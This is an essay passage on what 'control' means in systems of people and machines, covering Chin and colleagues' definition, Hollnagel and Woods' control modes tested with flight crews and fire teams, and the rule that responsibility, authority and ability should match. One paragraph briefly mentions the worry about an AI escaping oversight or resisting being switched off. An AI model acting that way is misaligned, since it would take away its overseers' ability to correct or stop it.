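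The system must also have requisite variety, or enough different responses to deal with whatever disturbs it. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will do, its effective variety. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during normal business hours, so when an incident occurred outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians. Its aircraft were no less capable at night, but the air force's working hours kept it from using them.

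Finally, the goals of the people and machines inside a system must be sufficiently aligned with the entity's own. They need to be compatible only where they affect each other, so it doesn't matter to the delivery company if a driver spends his evenings learning the guitar. The American bank Wells Fargo rewarded staff based on how many additional accounts customers opened, and critics accused it of pushing this so hard that staff created numerous fake ones. The bank had an effective way to raise the number of accounts, but that number no longer measured what it wanted. Goals can also conflict between equals. Two booksellers on Amazon used automatic pricing systems that reacted to each other until a book was priced at more than $23 million, which nobody would pay.

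Alignment and variety often conflict. If a company dictates every turn its drivers make, they are less useful when a road is closed. Chin and colleagues connect this to Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which more control in some areas tends to mean less in others. An employer that wants its experts to solve a difficult problem may have to stop directing how they work.

The four aspects overlap. An investigator of the *Challenger* disaster could blame insufficient variety, because the seal failed in the cold, or misaligned goals, because NASA's drive for 24 flights a year conflicted with launching safely. Chin and colleagues accept that several descriptions can be right at once, so the four aspects are more useful as a checklist than as a way of finding the single cause of a failure. Each description suggests a different remedy, such as a better seal, a better way of deciding whether to launch,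 or a less ambitious schedule.

### Whose control, and over which goal

Chin and colleagues express their definition as a function, f(g, s), which returns "yes" if the goal g is plausible and the system s has a high chance of achieving it. An entity is in control of a goal if it has a system available for which the function returns "yes". For example, a commuter may be in control of getting home tonight but not of getting home by six. An entity is in control in general if it only ever chooses combinations of goals and systems for which the function returns "yes".

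The general version makes it too easy to gain control by wanting less. A prisoner who has given up on everything except reading and exercising in his cell would count as in control, because he chooses only goals he can reach. Chin and colleagues could reply that they count losing the ability to set goals in one area as a partial loss of control. They also observe that wealth expands the goals a person can plausibly pursue. But then anyone judging how much control a person has must consider all the goals she could reach, as well as the ones she has chosen.

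Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant and on the level of the goal. If the iceberg had ruptured only four of the *Titanic*'s watertight compartments, the crew would have lost control of those compartments but could probably have sailed on to New York. It ruptured five, and the ship sank. The captain lost the ship and his life. Some passengers lost their belongings and arrived late, but achieved the more important goal of surviving. A driver who steals a truckload of parcels may be fully in control, while his employer has lost control of delivering them.

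For Chin and colleagues, people lose control when they can no longer set their goals or reliably reach them, even if no machine gains control. Discussions of AI often use "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean a machine escaping human oversight. A court could lose some control in the broader sense if it received more AI-generated fake evidence than it could examine, since such evidence takes much less effort to produce than to check. The court would then be less able to reach sound verdicts. Many organisations could also lose control at the same time. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so a failure at one of these companies could disrupt many others.

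This usefully draws attention to ordinary failures, but it makes "loss of control" a very broad term, which could include a flood that stops a court from working. People who worry about an AI system that resists being switched off are worried about an opponent that can adapt to what they do, which a flood can't. Chin and colleagues can describe this danger as an entity with misaligned goals, but they would have to distinguish it from many other ways of losing control.

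### Awareness and power without responsibility

The account includes awareness, because a control loop has to sense its surroundings and a good decision requires a model of them. But this awareness is in the system, and the entity in control may have little of it. A family whose heating works well is in control of the temperature even if none of them knows how the boiler works or what it is doing.

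Power fits this account more easily. Intervention and intrinsic variety correspond to ability, and effective variety also covers part of authority, because it depends on which decisions a system treats as acceptable. The technician who knows how to restart a lift but isn't allowed to has the intrinsic variety to do it, though she lacks the effective variety if she obeys the rule. This improves on the feedback-loop account, under which she had everything she needed to act. However, it does not distinguish a rule that someone had the right to impose from a habit or setting with the same effect.

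Chin and colleagues do not include responsibility in their definition of control or in the four aspects. They quote a military definition on which a commander's control includes "the responsibility for implementing orders or directives", but leave this out of their own. Their closest equivalent is a goal that one entity sets for another, such as the company's instruction to deliver a load. They treat a driver who steals the load as having a misaligned goal, and one who has a heart attack as having lost the ability to set goals. The company fails to deliver in both cases, but they leave out that only the thief broke a duty.

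Someone can therefore have either control in this sense or responsibility without having the other. Control can also belong to a group so loosely organized that it would be hard to find anyone to question.

### Whether anyone can control a social system

Some theorists think it is a mistake to talk of controlling a society or an organisation. They draw on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. *Organisaatio Luhmannin autopoieettisen systeemiteorian mukaan tulkittuna* (Hyyryläinen, 2024) applies his theory to organisations. In this theory, an organisation consists entirely of communication and continually reproduces itself through its own operations, a process called autopoiesis. Its surroundings can affect it, but it handles outside influences using its own categories and ways of making decisions. For example, when a ministry tells schools to improve reading, each school turns the order into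 its own timetables and tests, and the result may differ greatly from what the minister intended.

According to Chin and colleagues, Watson and Brezovec concluded in 2025 that nobody can command a complex system from outside, only "perturb" it. They compare political systems to turbulent ecologies that can change suddenly, and call control a fantasy that is collapsing. They instead recommend "attunement", which means intervening in ways that work within a system's own logic. In *Inviting systemic self-organization* (2023), Kimmel similarly argues that regulating a complex system takes skill in "riding on" its dynamics, and that people should not work against those dynamics to control it.

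Chin and colleagues reply that attunement is very close to what they mean by control. Someone who observes how a system works, shapes the conditions around it and nudges it is doing much the same thing as the company that offers its drivers a bonus. They think the disagreement is largely about framing. They also argue that without the word "control" we couldn't distinguish a government that can steer its economy from one that can't.

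The reply works where these indirect methods reliably produce the chosen result, as a delivery bonus often does. But if Watson and Brezovec are right that political systems react unpredictably, a government that intervenes in one will often not get the result it wanted, and so would lack control by Chin and colleagues' own definition. The disagreement is therefore partly about facts, and the answer may differ between a delivery company and a national economy.

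### Whether control is worth having

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, describes control in more detail. It can be direct, as when someone steers a car, or indirect, as when she tells a chauffeur where to go. It can also be more or less robust, since a skilled driver keeps control in bad weather and a poor one may not. He also lists five dimensions of control, each a matter of degree. The example of a robot vacuum cleaner shows how they differ.

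| Nyholm's dimension | A woman with a robot vacuum cleaner | Nearest element |
|---|---|---|
| It follows her values, wishes or instructions | It cleans the rooms she wants cleaned | None; closest to goal alignment |
| She understands it | She knows why it avoids the black rug | Awareness |
| She can monitor it | She can see on her phone where it is | Awareness |
| She can intervene and steer it | She can send it to the kitchen | Power |
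| She can change, update or stop it | She can alter its schedule or switch it off | Power |

According to Nyholm, a person has the most control when she has all of these in full and her control is robust. More often, several people share control, and perhaps nobody has much.

Nyholm would judge some cases differently from Chin and colleagues. If the woman doesn't know how her vacuum cleaner works but her floors are always clean, Chin and colleagues could say she is in control of having clean floors, while Nyholm would say she lacks one dimension of control. Understanding becomes more important when conditions change, because it may help her deal with a problem the machine has not had before. Chin and colleagues could therefore count understanding towards reliability, which would bring the two accounts closer.

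Nyholm's main concern is whether control is good. Control over a machine usually helps keep people safe, but he borrows Yampolskiy's example of a self-driving car that obeys every spoken order, even one to stop in the middle of a motorway. He also thinks some forms of control are good or bad in themselves. People admire self-control for its own sake, and generally think it wrong for one adult to control another even if no further harm follows.

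This leads Nyholm to a dilemma about robots that look and behave like people. Losing control of one could be dangerous, but having complete control of it could symbolise one person's control over another. He doubts that robots will ever really be persons, so he objects to what such control would represent. He recommends against building humanlike robots without a very strong reason.

Vacek replied in 2023 that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable, and that nobody should seek complete control. Vacek also pointed out that controlling other people can be acceptable, as when teachers and employers do it within the limits of their roles. This weakens the dilemma, because a robot's owner might be more like a reasonable employer than a slave owner, but it does not establish where those limits lie for a robot.

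Chin and colleagues respond that their account requires only that people keep control of the things they care about, such as a reliable supply of food, which they may be able to do without directly controlling AI systems. This avoids Nyholm's dilemma about robots but not his wider point about people. A government that restricts free speech to stay in power may reach its goals reliably, and Chin and colleagues recognise that it increases its own control and reduces the people's. Their definition describes what each side gains or loses but gives no reason to prefer one side's control to the other's.

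## Control as something people and machines have together

Chin and colleagues distinguish an entity, which sets a goal, from the system it uses to reach that goal. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who began the field of cognitive systems engineering in the early 1980s, instead treat people and machines that pursue a goal together as a single unit, a joint cognitive system. They attribute control to that unit. In an airliner, this unit consists of the two pilots, the autopilot and the aircraft's other technical systems.

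They define a cognitive system as one that can change its behaviour based on experience to limit disorder. A family with a thermostat qualifies, but an ordinary thermostat alone doesn't, because it can't learn.

When a pilot selects a westward heading and the autopilot holds it, the pilot chooses the direction and the autopilot moves the control surfaces. Because each does part of the work, it is more useful to ask whether the two together are keeping the aircraft on its route than to ask which of them is in control. *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), guidance from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations (IFATCA), describes this as a change from studying how people interact with technology to studying how they act through it.

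The older question of whether the person or the machine is in control still matters when someone has to act immediately. A driver whose car has just swerved by itself needs to know whether she or the software is steering. On the joint view, which treats driver and car as one unit, she is asking how they are dividing the work at that moment.

According to *Hollnagel's test* (Woods and Branlat, 2010), Hollnagel examines any new technology by asking what it means to be in control and how control can be amplified. He finds the answers in how the whole system behaves, rather than in the technology itself. A better autopilot therefore doesn't necessarily give the crew and aircraft together more control.

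### The four control modes

According to *How to assess team performance in terms of control* (Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson, 2012), Hollnagel and Woods describe being in control as the ability to maintain a control mode despite disturbances and to regain one after losing it. A control mode is a degree of order in what a joint system does. Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model has four.

| Mode | Goals | Time people feel they have | Evaluation of results | Choice of actions |
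|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Plenty | Elaborate | From models and predictions |
| Tactical | Several, within limits | Enough | Detailed | From plans and experience |
| Opportunistic | One or two, which may compete | Just enough | Concrete | From habit and association |
| Scrambled | One, perhaps irrelevant to the task | Too little | Rudimentary | At random |

The model also contains a control loop, in which feedback changes how people understand the situation and therefore what they do next. The four modes describe how orderly that loop is.

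The mode depends mainly on how much time people feel they have, which depends on the actual time available, how fast the process is changing, how competent they are, and how much help they get from their organisation and their displays. Unexpected events make people feel they have less time by interrupting their plans, and people who can't predict what comes next can't prepare for it. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues explain in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model* that people in the scrambled mode panic after a wrong action, because the goal is further away and they have even less time to reach it, but begin to feel that they have time again after a correct action brings the goal closer.

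For example, a couple are driving to a ferry in a car that helps with steering and speed. Before leaving, they compare two routes, check the forecast and allow a spare hour, which is strategic control. On the motorway they have tactical control. They follow the plan while the car keeps its lane, and he occasionally compares their expected arrival time with the ferry's departure. Control becomes opportunistic when they find the road closed and take the first exit because the van in front does. It becomes scrambled when heavy rain hides the lane markings and the steering assistance cuts out. He reads out a turning they have already passed, and she brakes, speeds up and presses the nearest button.

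She then pulls into a lay-by, which gives them time but brings them no closer to the ferry. They pick a main road they recognise, work out a route from it, and finally consider whether the evening ferry would be better. Their driving skill hasn't changed, but they have gone back up through the modes.

Taken literally, the definition would count a team that panicked steadily for an hour as maintaining a control mode. Lindbom and colleagues avoid this by ranking the modes from strategic (high control) to scrambled (low or no control). But they also note that Hollnagel and Woods don't consider any mode preferable in general, because the right one depends on the context. Someone choosing a queue at the supermarket doesn't need a strategy. *The Human in Control* makes the related point that nobody can specify most work completely in advance, so people have to vary what they do, and analysts shouldn't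 simply sort the results into right and wrong. This is reasonable, but anyone using the definition then has to decide separately how much order a situation requires.

### The four layers of control

A crew runs several control loops at once, which Hollnagel and Woods's Extended Control Model arranges in four layers. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model to airliners and changes some of the names.

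| Original layer | What happens there | Example in an airliner | Name in the later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Setting and changing goals | Deciding whether to land at another airport | Goal setting |
| Monitoring | Making plans and checking progress | Working out a new flight path | Planning |
| Regulating | Carrying out the tasks in a plan | Setting the speed the autopilot should hold | Regulating, or task execution |
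| Tracking | Acting directly on the process | Moving the thrust levers | Tracking, or action execution |

Each layer sets goals for the layer below and receives feedback from it. Hollnagel and Woods insist that there are several layers, but not that there are exactly four. The layer called tracking is unrelated to the tracking condition in the philosophy of meaningful human control. That condition requires a system to respond to human reasons.

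People or machines can do the work at a given layer, and the division of work can change during a flight. An autopilot may do most of the tracking until it fails and the crew have to fly by hand. Control can also be good at one layer and poor at another. If the destination airport closes and nobody reconsiders the goal, an autopilot may still hold its course there perfectly.

### Tests on teams and flight crews

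Stanton and colleagues ran what they considered the first independent test of the Contextual Control Model. Twenty-four teams of four, mostly students, spent about an hour balancing supply and demand on a simulated gas network, with each member running one of its four areas. Half the teams sat together, and half worked in separate rooms with telephones and a video link. Some saw realistic pictures of valves and gas holders, while others saw a hexagon that changed shape as the network went out of balance. A researcher watched the recordings and assigned each minute to one of the model's control modes.

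The model predicts that teams will move between neighbouring modes, and they did in all but 5 of the 280 changes. Teams often recovered, going from scrambled to opportunistic 45 times and from opportunistic to tactical 77 times, but they went from tactical to strategic only 5 times. This fits Hollnagel's suggestion that people who regain control in an emergency typically do so at the tactical level.

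However, the prediction wasn't very demanding, because any quantity that changes gradually, such as temperature, would also mostly move between neighbouring points on its scale. The result therefore mainly supports the claim that the modes form a scale. It doesn't show that the feeling of having time moves teams along that scale, because Stanton and colleagues didn't measure that feeling. One researcher did most of the coding, and a second checked only three of the 24 recordings, though their ratings agreed fairly well (correlation 0.79).

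The comparison of rooms is more useful for the joint view. Teams that sat together spent more time in the tactical mode than separated teams with the hexagon, and less time in the scrambled mode than separated teams with the realistic pictures. The groups had similar engineering experience, which suggests that control depended partly on how the experimenters arranged people and equipment, though there were only six teams in each condition.

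Lindbom and colleagues wanted a method that an assessor could use on any team. They divided an exercise into five-minute intervals and recorded whether, in each one, the team sought information, compared options, followed a procedure, or dropped its plans because of an interruption such as a ringing telephone. Afterwards the team filled in a questionnaire together on topics including its goals, time and predictions. Each observation and answer counts towards one or more modes, the observations and questionnaire carry equal weight, and the result is the mode with the highest total.

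They tried this on 22 Swedish fire officers, who worked in two groups of eleven as the support staff for an incident commander. The first exercise was the crash of an airliner with 85 passengers, and the second was an accident with a lorry carrying hazardous goods. In the first, one group stayed mostly in the opportunistic mode and became scrambled three times for five minutes, while the other was tactical throughout. In the second, both groups were mostly tactical. The participants and their instructors thought the second session went better, and the instructors thought the second group was generally better.

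The scoring can be fragile. Twenty-five minutes into the crash exercise, the first group scored 0.92 for opportunistic and 0.31 for scrambled. In the next five minutes it stopped seeking information, and the evaluator couldn't observe whether it was comparing options. Its opportunistic score fell to 0.42 and its scrambled score rose to 0.56, so it counted as scrambled. If the evaluator had again seen the group accept the first option that came up, its opportunistic score would have been about 0.67, and it would have counted as opportunistic. The group's questionnaire answers were the same for both intervals.

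The exercises were also hard to compare, because the staff running them added pressure when a team was coping well. Both groups did the exercises in the same order with another lecture in between, so practice or teaching could explain the improvement. Lindbom and colleagues did not compare the modes with independent measures of success, and they recommended testing whether different assessors would give the same scores.

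Woltjer and colleagues studied working airline pilots in a simulator at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. In the first of two experiments, 12 crews approached a runway in a simulated Boeing 747. Strong wind and poor visibility forced them to abandon the landing and climb away. During the climb the autopilot stopped following the heading they had selected, and then a bird strike stopped one engine and damaged two others, which surged and stalled until the pilots reduced thrust. Three industry experts scored the crews by the percentage of expected actions they took. Two researchers then assigned control modes to nine crews with scores near the top or bottom. Four of them show the range:

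| Crew | Managing the engines | Flying the second approach |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Opportunistic, then scrambled: 43% | Mainly opportunistic, partly scrambled: 0% |
| 6 | Between tactical and strategic: 71% | Between strategic and tactical: 75% |
| 11 | Opportunistic: 29% | Tactical, then strategic: 75% |
| 12 | Opportunistic, then scrambled: 14% | Mainly scrambled, partly opportunistic: 13% |

Crew 12 had just enough time to manage the engines, but then turned towards the runway early and left itself too little time. Crew 11 managed the engines poorly, but bought time before the second approach and planned further ahead. Higher modes generally went with higher scores, though not always. Two other crews each scored 63 per cent on the approach, but the researchers rated one as tactical and the other as mainly opportunistic.

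The better crews also moved regularly between the layers of the Extended Control Model. They acted, checked the result and, when necessary, changed the plan or the goal. Crew 5 discussed its engines at length without acting on what it found. Other crews kept following a plan that no longer suited the situation.

The second experiment used a simulated Airbus A330 leaving Amsterdam. An engine's oil overheated, lightning damaged the thrust controls, and a storm approached the airport. Woltjer and colleagues report results for nine crews. The four with the highest scores for anticipation all landed in Brussels, where the weather was better. Four of the other five landed in Amsterdam, and the fifth tried to land there twice before going to Brussels. Some of the lower-scoring crews became preoccupied with immediate problems such as the engines, while others quickly chose Amsterdam without considering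 other airports.

These studies give a plausible picture of how crews lose and regain control, but they are weak evidence that the modes explain performance. The researchers used available time as one criterion for assigning a mode, so time and mode are partly linked by definition. In the first experiment, choosing crews from both ends of the scale probably made the match with the experts' scores look stronger, and Woltjer and colleagues offer no statistical test of that match. In the second, crews could earn one of the six anticipation points by not landing in Amsterdam. Without that point, one of the four highest-scoring crews would only tie with a crew that landed there.

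### Showing who acts when

A control mode describes a whole team, so it doesn't show which member is doing what. The Joint Control Framework, which Lundberg and Johansson published in 2021, is more useful for seeing this. An analyst draws a timeline for each pairing of an actor with a process, such as a controller with an aircraft, and marks every perception, decision and action on it. Each mark goes on one of six levels, which range from physical facts, such as a ship's position, to a judgement about what is going on.

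Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains*, used the framework to compare air, sea and rail traffic control. They asked eight experienced operators to reconstruct a typical difficult case from each. In the air example, the controller notices that two aircraft are on course to pass too close together, confirms this with conflict-detection software and reroutes one. In the rail example, the controller overlooks a signal that should have been switched to green and finds out only when the driver of a stopped train telephones.

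In all three cases, the information had been available for some time before the operator noticed it. The timelines show this delay, and then the shift from watching traffic in general to working on one problem. An analyst can also use them to find a handover, by looking for the moment when one actor's decisions and actions stop and another's begin. For example, if a car's software stopped steering at noon and the driver first touched the wheel four seconds later, the timelines would show four seconds in which neither was steering, even if, according to the manual, one of them always was.

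Lundberg and colleagues followed the operators' attention more than handovers between actors. The cases were reconstructions, so the exact timings are uncertain. Their comparison shows how authority can vary between similar jobs. An air traffic controller can instruct an aircraft to change course, but an operator who sees a ship heading for shallow water can only give the crew information and advice. The ship's master remains responsible for its safety.

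### Who answers for a joint system

When a crew and autopilot are considered as one unit, a court cannot question that unit and an airline cannot retrain it, as they could a single pilot. The airline can retrain the pilots and the manufacturer can rewrite the software, but each changes only part of the unit.

The main difficulty with the joint view as an account of control is that it doesn't establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. Woltjer and colleagues attribute misunderstandings about autopilots and engines to the crew and automation together, rather than to individual pilots. This is useful for designing a display or a training course. But a passenger's family may want to know who should answer for a crash, and they can't learn that from hearing that "the joint system was in a scrambled mode". Crew 12 ran short of time because it turned early. The model can be used to explain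 how the turn reduced the crew's control, but not to judge whether the pilots should have known better.

IFATCA accepts that only people can be responsible. It argues that the operator, supervisor, designer, managers and politicians produce a system's performance together and therefore share responsibility for it. As a federation of controllers' associations, IFATCA has an interest in this conclusion, because controllers are often the last people to act before an accident. It also writes that a person can delegate responsibility to technology she trusts. That makes sense only if she is delegating a task, since a machine has no duties in Porter and colleagues' framework.

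Responsibility should follow from how people designed the joint system. For each layer of control, an investigator can ask who assigned the work to a person or a machine, and whether they provided the time, information and authority to do it. Suppose an autopilot stops following its heading without any warning, and the aircraft flies into a storm. If the designers relied on the pilots to notice but gave them no clear indication, the designers should answer for that decision. The airline should answer for the training it provided, and the pilots for what they did with the information they had. Asking these questions also helps investigators find what Woods calls a double bind, in which people answer for outcomes they lack the authority to change.

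The reply makes the joint view much more useful for judging responsibility, because it leads back to people who can explain their choices. It works less well when the system has changed since it was designed. Operators invent shortcuts, managers cut staff, and software updates move work from one layer to another, so the original plan may no longer describe who does what. The investigator then has to work out who was doing what on the day.

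Under a joint design, one person can still be mainly responsible for a failure. If a manager knowingly disabled a warning to save money, and the crew then missed the fault it would have shown, there would be good reason to single out the manager. This example counts against IFATCA's claim that, on the joint view, it makes no sense to single out one person as mainly responsible.

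## Control as a match between responsibility, authority and ability

One group of engineers holds that a person is in control when she has the authority to do what she is responsible for and the ability to use that authority well. They treat a mismatch between these as a failure of control, even before anything goes wrong. For example, a manager who disables a warning has authority that the crew lack, yet an inquiry may blame the crew for missing the fault.

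### Billings's premise

Billings (1991) began *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a set of guidelines written for NASA, with aviation law. American regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority so that he can fulfil his responsibility for the safety of the flight. Billings assumed that pilots would keep this responsibility no matter how much of the flying was automated, and argued that they must therefore keep the authority as well. He thought hardly anyone disputed the assumption about responsibility. Even the planners of a new automated air traffic control system expected pilots to remain responsible for their aircraft, and controllers for keeping aircraft apart. Billings saw the main issue as whether pilots and controllers would have enough authority to fulfil those responsibilities.

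A captain who may overrule the autopilot at any time but can't tell what it is doing has little effective authority. Billings reasoned that a pilot can command only if she is involved in the flight, and can be involved only if she knows what is happening. She must also be able to monitor the automation, and it must behave predictably, or she won't recognise a fault. Billings also wanted designers to ensure that automation never put an aircraft into a state the crew couldn't manage if the automation failed. For example, moving fuel between many tanks to keep an aircraft balanced is complicated enough to justify automation, but the crew must understand the process and be able to take it over.

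Billings's main reason for keeping pilots in command was safety. Automation fails, sometimes in ways that nobody predicted, and people are better at coping with surprises. There is also an argument from fairness, that nobody should answer for a flight she could not command. If automation became much more reliable than pilots, the safety argument would no longer favour giving them the final say. The fairness argument would allow an airline either to return the pilot's authority or to relieve her of the responsibility. Billings's premise is conditional, so it doesn't determine which the airline should do. In his view, designers would have to show conclusively that their systems would not fail before anyone considered removing pilots from command.

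He also did not want aircraft to carry out every command without confirmation. Cutting off the fuel to both engines of a twin-engined airliner in flight is almost certainly a mistake, and he thought the aircraft should prompt the pilot to confirm such a command. The pilot keeps her authority because she can still confirm it.

### The double bind in a nuclear plant

Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, build on Billings's premise and describe what happens when organisations ignore it. In a responsibility-authority double bind, people are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to take the actions they think it requires. Whatever they do, someone who knows the outcome can later call it an error. An organisation can create this bind by insisting on written procedures or by installing a machine that diagnoses problems and plans the response. Woods and colleagues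 report a study of each.

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the American nuclear regulator encouraged power companies to write detailed procedures for their work. The managers of one plant required staff to follow every procedure to the letter. In a 1993 study, Hirschhorn examined how the plant reconciled this rule with the need to adapt.

The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, and situations arose that their writers had not foreseen. A mechanic who followed a faulty procedure was responsible for the poor job that resulted. If he deviated from it, he had broken the rule and was also responsible for any problem his own method caused. If he waited for formal permission, he delayed the work. The licensed staff could face personal fines for errors. They could ask for changes to a procedure, but the process was slow and cumbersome. Many therefore used what Hirschhorn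 called a "covert work system", which one worker described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

So workers kept using their discretion, but the policy led them to hide some of it, which presumably left managers knowing less about how people actually did the work. The study covers a single plant, however, and doesn't compare it with one that gave its staff more freedom. It is good evidence that the double bind exists and that people work around it, but not that the double bind made the plant less safe.

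*Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants* (Bourrier, 1996) suggests how a plant can keep its rule and still avoid this bind. Both plants in the study also required "verbatim compliance", which Bourrier argues needs either some explicit tolerance in the field or enough resources to change procedures very quickly. One plant had as many section engineers as foremen, and during planned shutdowns the engineers worked in the foremen's offices. A mechanic's lack of authority to change a procedure matters less if an engineer at the next desk can get a faulty step corrected within minutes, because the mechanic then need not choose between obeying the procedure and doing the job properly.

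Bourrier also describes a milder mismatch that would be dangerous to fix by giving maintenance staff more authority. Maintenance crews cannot start work on equipment until a shift supervisor in operations agrees, and supervisors sometimes postpone jobs. Managers may then blame the maintenance foreman for leaving expensive workers idle, although he couldn't start the work. But the supervisor has good reason to refuse, since some cooling must stay available even when the reactor is shut down. Managers would do better to stop blaming the foreman for the delay, or to help both departments agree on a schedule beforehand. At one plant, a planning centre of almost a hundred people coordinated the schedule, and Bourrier found very little friction. The other plant had a smaller planning service and left the departments to negotiate directly, which they found difficult but valued.

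### When advice takes over authority

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians working with an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to a problem. In the kind of arrangement they examined, the person collects answers to the program's questions, and the program produces a diagnosis. A person who wants to work on the problem himself has to do so separately.

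As Woods and colleagues summarise the results, this arrangement coped badly with complications. Somebody has to notice when conditions are unusual, when a technician has carried out an instruction wrongly or when the program has a bug, and a person who only fetches data is poorly placed to do so. He is still responsible for the diagnosis. He will look wrong afterwards if he rejected a correct answer, accepted an incorrect one, or rightly distrusted the program but couldn't find the fault himself.

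The summary gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often the arrangement failed or how the technicians would have done alone. Woods was an author of both the study and the book, so the book is not an independent check on the study. He and his colleagues call the evidence on splitting responsibility from authority "limited but consistent", which seems fair.

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods described how a program that only gives advice can take over authority. His hypothetical program selects the facts the user must enter, so it defines the problem before the user has any say. Some designers had even suggested letting doctors enter facts they considered important, although the program would not use them. At the end, the user can only accept or reject the answer. Woods expected people in this position either to reject everything, perhaps by finding grounds to call the machine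 unreliable, or to stop deciding for themselves. When someone refers a problem to a human specialist, the specialist usually takes over the responsibility along with the authority, but a program can't take responsibility.

A sensible person might stop using her authority to overrule a machine if doing so makes the results worse. Suppose a program diagnoses 1,000 faults and gets 900 right. A technician recognises 60 of the 100 wrong diagnoses, but she also doubts 90 of the right ones. Assume generously that she always finds the true fault when the program is wrong. If she overrules the program whenever she has doubts, she corrects 60 diagnoses and spoils 90, so the total falls to 870. She would do better to accept every diagnosis, but then all 100 errors would get through and she would be responsible for them.

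A more skilled technician who doubts only 30 of the right answers would raise the total to 930 by acting on her doubts. But suppose her employer punishes a mistaken override three times as severely as a mistaken acceptance. Acting on her doubts then brings her 30 × 3 = 90 units of punishment, while ignoring them brings 60. She protects herself by accepting the program's answers, and the employer loses the 30 extra correct diagnoses. Both technicians have the formal authority to override the program, but the less skilled one lacks the ability to use it well, and the more skilled one would be punished more for using it than for accepting the program's answers.

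Woods's remedy is for the program to criticise the user's own plan, warn her of side effects or remind her of information she has overlooked. He cites studies of people advising computer users. The unsatisfactory advisers asked for facts and then announced a solution, while the better ones worked through the problem with the user. Working together also helps the user keep the knowledge she needs to judge the advice. Woods quotes a complaint about software that designs circuits by itself but leaves five wires unconnected, so the engineer has to rethink the whole layout to finish it.

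### Adding ability to the match

A person can have full authority over a system she is responsible for and still be unable to control it. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, an international group of nuclear safety advisers stressed that one senior member of a plant's operating staff should have "complete authority and responsibility" for the plant's safety, according to Power Magazine. But the accident's causes included the reactor's physics and the design of its control elements. An operator with complete authority over the plant that night could not have redesigned the reactor, and might not have known what its design made dangerous.

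The framework that Frank Flemisch and his co-authors published in 2012 therefore adds ability to responsibility and authority. Its fourth concept is control, which means influencing a situation so that it develops, or stays, as the controller prefers. Flemisch and his co-authors relate responsibility, authority and ability in a rule:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person's responsibility should not exceed her authority to control the system, and her authority should not exceed her ability. The double bind breaks the first part of this rule, because the person is responsible for more than she has authority to control. A learner driver alone on a motorway breaks the second part, because her authority exceeds her ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues later reused the rule in their work on meaningful human control.

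Flemisch and his co-authors also distinguish control authority, which is permission to do part of the task, from permission to change who does what. A car may be allowed to steer but not to decide when it steers. In HAVEit, a European research project on automated vehicles, the driver could normally switch between levels of automation, while the car could only suggest a change. However, the car could increase its own role for emergency braking, or if the driver ignored repeated requests to take over. It could also hand control back when it reached its limits or detected that the driver was drowsy or distracted. The Tesla update that lets software switch itself on before a collision similarly gives the software some authority to change who is driving.

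HAVEit's driver could override the car in an emergency even if she was too slow to deal with the danger. This breaks the right-hand inequality, but the engineers accepted it because the law required drivers to be able to override at any time. Billings's premise gives a better reason for the exception. To take authority away from a driver who lacks ability, the car has to judge her ability, and its judgement may be wrong. The case for letting the car decide is strongest when a human clearly can't react in time and a false alarm would do little harm.

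### A handover from car to driver

Suppose a car drives itself on a motorway while the driver reads, as its maker allows. Her 20 per cent of the driving task is to choose the route and be ready to take over. The software then meets roadworks it can't handle and gives her the whole task at once. For the next few seconds she can manage perhaps 40 per cent of it, because she can hold the wheel and brake but doesn't know what is beside or behind her. The percentages are only illustrative.

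| Situation | Her responsibility | Her authority | Her ability | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software drives while she reads | 20 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| It hands over everything at once | 100 | 100 | 40 | No, authority exceeds ability |
| The maker accepts blame for those seconds but changes nothing else | 40 | 100 | 40 | No, authority exceeds ability |
| The car limits what she can do, but she still answers for everything | 100 | 40 | 40 | No, responsibility exceeds authority |
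| It warns her early enough to look around first | 100 | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| It keeps the rest of the task until she is ready, and its maker answers for that part | 40 | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| It stops in a safe place and then hands over | 100 | 100 | 100 | Yes |

The last three rows show different ways to restore the match. An early warning raises the driver's ability. A gradual handover lowers her authority and responsibility together. Stopping first makes the task easier, so her existing ability is enough. Changing only her responsibility or only her authority doesn't work. If the maker accepts the blame but nothing else changes, she still has to steer through roadworks before she is ready. If the car only limits her steering, she is in a double bind because she remains responsible for steering she can't fully control.

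A designer also has to check the car's ability. If the roadworks leave the software able to do only 30 per cent of the task and the driver can do 40 per cent, the two can manage at most 70 per cent between them, and the gradual handover fails even though the driver's own shares match. Only an early warning or a safe stop will work in that case. HAVEit combined several of these ideas by having the car keep control until it had clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as force on the steering wheel or a pedal, and otherwise bring itself to a safe stop. Those signs are weaker evidence than they seem, because a driver can grip the wheel without having noticed the lorry behind her.

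### Two buttons and the meaning of ability

The percentages don't define what it means to be able to do something. Logicians who study strategic ability define this precisely for people with incomplete information. For example, a worker faces a runaway machine with two identical buttons. One stops the machine and the other speeds it up, but she doesn't know which is which.

| | If the left button is the stop button | If the right button is the stop button |
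|---|---|---|
| She presses left | The machine stops | The machine speeds up |
| She presses right | The machine speeds up | The machine stops |

Suppose the left button is in fact the stop button. Pressing it would stop the machine, and nothing prevents her from doing so. She also knows that one of the two buttons would work. But she can't tell which column describes her situation, so any plan she makes must use the same button in both. Logicians call this a uniform plan. Neither button works in both columns, so no uniform plan is certain to succeed.

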